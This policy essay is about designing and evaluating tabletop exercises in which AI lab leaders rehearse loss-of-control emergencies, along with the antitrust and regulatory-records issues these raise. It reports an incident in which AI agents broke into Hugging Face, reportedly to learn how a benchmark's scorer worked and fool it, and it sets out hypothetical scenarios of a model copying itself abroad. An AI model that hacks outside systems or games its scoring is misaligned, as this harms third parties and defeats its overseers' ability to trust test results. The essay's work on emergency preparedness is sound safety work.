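In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, governments to share intelligence, and AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The last of these would have helped Hugging Face. But the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber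 threat warning* noted. Attacks on critical infrastructure, including US water systems, were under way at the time, so the July incident alone doesn't explain the letter. The letter was about attackers who use AI, and a lab could do everything it asked for without changing how it tests its own models.

### Real incidents as teachers

In one respect, we can learn more from the incident than from any exercise on record. It led a frontier lab to stop some of its most valuable work within weeks, and the company published what it had changed and roughly what some of it cost. These records were made at the time, so historians won't have to rely on Altman's memory decades later, and they are fuller than those available for Proud Prophet.

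The Hugging Face attack was no easier to interpret than a scenario, though. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. Five weeks later, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some people outside the company called the episode a marketing stunt. Altman said that month that the world was already in the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that the attack did not prove this, because the models were trying to finish a task people had given them and had not begun to set their own goals or sustain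 themselves.

The limited damage could also have encouraged complacency, as near misses often do. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which presents it as a disaster that almost happened. In the experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, people who saw a near miss that way took more precautions, so the wording may have mattered. The company's leaders could choose how to describe the attack, whereas in an exercise the facilitator usually has a large say in how events are described.

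Exercises are still useful even if real incidents teach leaders more. Nobody can schedule an incident or make sure it is harmless, and OpenAI's involved Hugging Face without its agreement. A rehearsal in June could have started with a researcher noticing that an agent had reached the internet. The players would then have had to decide whom the researcher should tell and who could stop the tests. OpenAI had to fill those gaps in August, and a rehearsal could have revealed them without anyone being frightened first.

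## How to run an exercise whose effect can be tested

An organiser should choose between rehearsal, research and persuasion before inviting anyone. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox made identifying the objective the first task in planning a game. They had run more than 30 trial games, early versions of Intelligence Rising, which combined training with exploring possible futures. Their main evidence of the effect on players was that most wanted to play again, but people can enjoy a game without learning from it.

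### Who should play

A rehearsal should involve the people who would do the job in a real emergency, using the real phone numbers, the real chain of authority and, if possible, a real shutdown command aimed at a test copy of a model. The chief executive should miss some of the runs, so that the deputy finds out whether data centre staff will take an order from anyone else. At OpenAI, staff on duty now make the first decision on the most severe alerts, so they should practise stopping the model, and the chief executive should practise deciding when to restart it.

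A rehearsal doesn't need many trials, because a single failure can reveal a fault, such as nobody knowing who may give the order to stop. Running the drill again six months later shows whether anyone fixed the fault. Stix and colleagues want governments and companies to have easily enacted emergency plans, and a drill is the obvious way to test whether a plan is easy to enact.

To learn how leaders decide, researchers need to let them play freely, with no ending fixed in advance. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices predicted the outcomes of conflicts badly when they were only asked to imagine the other side's position. Groups that took the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided, which is a reason to watch leaders interact as well as interview them. But complete freedom makes runs hard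 to compare. In the early games, players chose their own roles and actions, and the designers had trouble finding patterns, so they built a version with set roles and rules. Someone studying lab heads would want to use the same opening and rules every time and let the players choose freely within them.

Researchers also need many runs. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, all four groups agreed on several points. If half of all such groups would agree on a given point, all four would do so about once in 16 tries, so a discussion of dozens of points will produce some unanimity by luck. With ten groups, all ten would agree by luck about once in a thousand tries.

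An organiser who wants to persuade participants has to compare the exercise with something cheaper. The simplest way is to randomly assign half of them to play and the other half to get a plain briefing of the same length, with the same facts, from the same expert. If both groups change their views equally, the organiser has no reason to keep paying for facilitators. Busy people may refuse to join if they might only get the briefing. The organiser can promise the briefing group a game later, but must hold it after the final survey so that the two groups can still be compared.

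### Writing the question down first

The Cold War record contains many stories about people who changed, and an organiser who waits to see what happens will probably add another. Organisers can guard against this by writing down, before the first run, whom they will invite, what they expect the exercise to change, how they will measure it and what result they would call a failure. Publishing this plan in advance would reveal the plot to the players, but a university can keep it sealed until the last run is over.

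The organisers should also promise to publish the result even if nothing changed, and to count the people who declined to come or didn't answer the second survey. The promise means little if the sponsor can veto publication. Neither a company that paid for a disappointing exercise nor the think tank that ran it has a commercial reason to publicise it.

Somebody other than the facilitator should record the players' views before the exercise, just after it and a year later, to avoid relying on what players remember long afterwards. The questions must let players report lessons the organiser doesn't want, which the World Climate survey largely failed to do. The table gives examples of what to ask the head of a lab and what to count.

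| Lesson | Statement the player rates from 0 to 100 | Actions to count over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | I would halt our best model on ambiguous evidence that it had escaped | A shutdown test on a working system; a written rule on who may restart a model |
| Hawkish | If a rival keeps going, we should speed up | Wider permissions for AI agents; shorter testing before release |
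| Reputational | After an incident, our greatest danger would be Congress and the press | New lobbyists or communications staff; a draft bill |

Actions matter more than ratings, because a leader can change a rating without committing to anything. The person counting the actions should not know which leaders played, since a judge who knows may see the exercise's influence in every new safety rule. Some actions will belong in two rows. A rule that the company adopts only because a new law requires it should not be counted.

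The survey a year later can also test players' memories, by asking them to recall the answers they gave before the exercise and comparing these with their original forms. Suppose a chief executive rated the cautious statement at 60 beforehand and 70 a year later, but remembers starting at 30. The executive would remember a 40-point change when the real change was 10. If many players made this kind of error, historians would have evidence for discounting accounts of exercises changing leaders' minds. If players remembered accurately, Thomas Reed and General Danilevich would deserve somewhat more trust than they now get, although they were recalling other people's reactions after much longer gaps.

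An exercise can also test players' judgment, not only their opinions. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) proposes scoring tabletop exercises about online manipulation campaigns on the quality of the decisions, how well players' confidence matches the facts, and whether the response is proportionate. Players give separate ratings for how sure they are that a campaign exists and how much harm it would do. Separate ratings also work well for a suspected escape. A lab head who is only 20% sure that a model has copied itself, but thinks an escape could be disastrous, has good reason to restrict the model's access at once and little reason yet to shut down every hospital that uses it.

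### Scenarios that do not supply the answer

A facilitator can steer players, just as the premise did in the AI Futures Project's game. In Avin and colleagues' unstructured games, the result of a player's move depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world. To address this, they held a debrief in which the facilitator revealed all hidden information and players wrote down any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

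That helps, but it comes after the players have played through the scenario. A stronger safeguard is to have people other than the organisers write the scenarios, including somebody who thinks loss of control is close and somebody who doubts it, and to settle the rules for consequences before anyone plays. The facilitator can then pick one of several premises at random.

The invented case of the lab whose model seems to have copied itself to servers abroad could have four versions with the same opening report:

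- The model did escape, and every hour of delay gives it more copies.
- The alarm is false. An engineer set up a backup and forgot to tell the security staff.
- The lab responds to a rival's progress by cutting its own tests short, and the tests it cut would have caught the escape.
- The lab pauses for a month, and a less careful rival releases a more dangerous model.

The false alarm is needed because a scenario in which every warning is real teaches leaders that shutting down does no harm. Stix and colleagues worry that people will "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, and that the public will come to see the danger as speculative. A leader who has halted the hospitals over a forgotten backup has learned something about the harm a needless shutdown does. The version in which racing fails lets a competitive player see how their own haste could cause the disaster. The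 version in which pausing fails is included for fairness, because leaving it out would mean deciding in advance that the hawkish lesson is wrong.

The facilitator should tell players that the mix of premises is not a forecast and that nobody knows the true proportion of false alarms. Otherwise, if one premise in four is a false alarm, players may leave believing that a quarter of real alarms will be false. Using several premises also leaves fewer players for each one, and the design soon needs more people than most organisers can find.

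### What twelve principals can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve principals rate the cautious statement on a 100-point scale before and after playing. On average they move 10 points towards caution, and their individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of how far the changes typically lie from the average) of 20 points.

The uncertainty in the average, which statisticians call the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Here it is 20 ÷ √12, or about 5.8 points. For a group of twelve, the 95% confidence interval stretches about 2.2 standard errors either side of the average:

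10 ± 2.2 × 5.8, or from about −3 to 23.

The data are consistent with an exercise that had no effect, one that slightly reduced caution, and one that changed minds dramatically. With 60 players and the same average and spread, the standard error would fall to about 2.6 and the interval would run from about 5 to 15, which at least excludes zero.

Sixty participants are still too few to show that the exercise works better than a briefing. If 30 of them play and move an average of 10 points, while the other 30 hear a briefing and move 4, the difference is 6 points, with a confidence interval of about −4 to 16. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points requires about 64 people in each group. People at the same table also influence each other, which reduces the information they provide. If the changes among players at the same table of twelve have a correlation of 0.1, 60 players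 provide about as much information as 29 people playing separately.

The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If six of the twelve principals moved 30 points towards caution and the other six moved 10 points away from it, the average would still be 10 and the standard deviation about 21. These figures are nearly the same, but half of the leaders would have drawn the opposite lesson from the one the organiser wanted. With so few people, the organiser should report every individual change, without names.

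There are too few lab heads to supply the sample on their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their chief executives and the head of SpaceXAI, which is not a member, make seven people. If all seven played, with the same average and spread as before, the interval would run from about −8 to 28. Even though those seven are the whole population, it would still be unclear whether the exercise moved them or whether they would have moved anyway, because the same people can't both play and not play in the same year. Repeating the exercise would provide more data on each person but would not add people to the sample.

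Records of individual companies can fill part of the gap, especially if the organiser controls the timing. Suppose four labs play one at a time, two months apart, in an order drawn by lot, and each first tests its shutdown order in the month after its own session. If the labs would have run these tests in the same four months anyway, the lottery had a one in 24 chance (about 4%) of matching their order. That is decent evidence from only four companies, though it would be much weaker if the labs were copying each other. A real incident could also make all four act in the same week, as the Hugging Face attack might have done. The dates would then show that the incident, not the exercise, probably caused the change.

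Including deputies would provide more players. Seven labs with nine or ten senior people each would supply more than 60, and officials' deputies could add to that. But a deputy may not decide as the principal would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players were poor at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Organisers could test how closely deputies match their principals by having a chief executive and the usual stand-in play the same scenario in separate rooms. If they make the same choice nine times in ten, the results from deputies probably carry over to their chiefs. If they differ half the time, the company shouldn't leave the decision to the stand-in without clearer instructions.

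### Time, candour and secrecy

Organisers can fairly object that leaders have no time for this. A dozen survey questions take ten minutes, and each leader answers them three times. Repeating the exercise with enough people is harder. In groups the size of RAND's, 64 players would need about five sessions, plus briefings for the comparison group, and testing several premises would multiply that. A small organiser may do better to drop persuasion as an aim and run a good rehearsal.

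The objection about candour is harder to answer. People who know a researcher is recording their answers may give safe ones, and a chief executive is unlikely to write that they would never be the first to stop. An outside researcher can store the forms under code numbers and publish only totals, but with seven lab heads even a total may reveal who said what. Choices made under pressure in the game are probably more honest than answers on a form. Caspar Weinberger's hidden part in Proud Prophet suggests a compromise. A principal could make decisions through a stand-in while one independent observer, sworn to secrecy, records the principal's reasoning.

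Governments also worry about leaks. Organisers can reduce that risk by keeping the players' choices secret and publishing only the method, the number of players and the size of the changes. Outsiders couldn't then check the choices, which are the most interesting part, but they could still check whether the organisers measured what they had promised to measure. They can't do that for Ivy League 82 or Proud Prophet.

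### Antitrust law and joint play

An exercise with several lab heads would be the best way to find out whether they could agree to stop together, but it is also the design most likely to alarm their lawyers. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in talks between the labs, only "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products.

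Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint contains no internal documents or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs built it from public statements and press reports, and present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. A joint exercise could produce minutes recording that two chief executives, in a fictional crisis, each said they would pause if the other did. A plaintiff's lawyer would want those minutes very much, even though a simulated promise is not a real agreement and a court might well see the difference.

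Playing separately avoids most of this. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Each lab could therefore play with its own staff while facilitators play its rivals, and a government could run the same scenario with every lab in turn. The organiser must not carry one lab's answers to another, because competitors can also collude through a go-between. The drawback is that nobody learns how the real rivals would respond to each other.

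Lawyers disagree about how much joint work is already legal. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an antitrust lawyer argues that the companies have more room than the debate about a waiver suggests. But the companies have not acted as if they have that room. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect foreign labs copying their models, and had not discussed how to counter the copying. If companies are this cautious about a threat they all share, they are unlikely to act out a joint pause in an exercise.

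In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Justice Department could give such guidance in a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge a plan. According to Just Security, these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. The process suits an exercise better, because the organisers can set the date six months ahead and describe exactly what the players will discuss. But federal guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September suit.

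A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt companies that exchange information in good faith about certain AI risks, including AI that people become much less able to monitor, contain or switch off. Testing and analysing such a risk would count as a valid purpose, so a joint exercise would probably qualify. But a company would have to prove that, apart from an insubstantial part, its only purpose was safety. An exercise that spent an hour on loss of control and an hour on handling Congress might fail that test, which is another reason to keep the reputational lesson out of the programme. If the players later wanted to agree a real delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department first.

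The people who wrote the Just Security article support the bill and advised its sponsors. The companies' wider request has met more resistance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view in its title, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Organisers planning for next year should assume there will be no exemption.

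### Records that somebody might demand

A company that runs an exercise alone still produces records that regulators could demand. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each for documents on subjects including security incidents and safeguards. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

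Curi does not mention exercise records, so it is only an inference that the FTC might seek them too. But an honest after-action report lists the safeguards that failed, and that list would help an investigator determine whether a company misled its customers about safety. The July bill would not protect the report, because it shields from public disclosure only the notice of a planned delay and information derived from that notice.

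A worried lawyer will suggest keeping no notes, but without notes no one can measure the exercise's effect. A company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation must preserve relevant records, so it can't count on deleting the notes later. Running the exercise through the legal department may protect the lawyers' advice, but it does not make the facts secret.

Organisers should keep two records. One is a log of facts, such as who received the first warning, how many minutes the shutdown took and when staff repaired each fault. The company should write it assuming a regulator will read it, and could publish it, much as OpenAI published its failures after the Hugging Face attack. The other holds the players' ratings and reasons under code numbers, and an outside researcher keeps it. A court could probably still order the researcher to hand it over, and the organisers should tell the players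 so before the first question.
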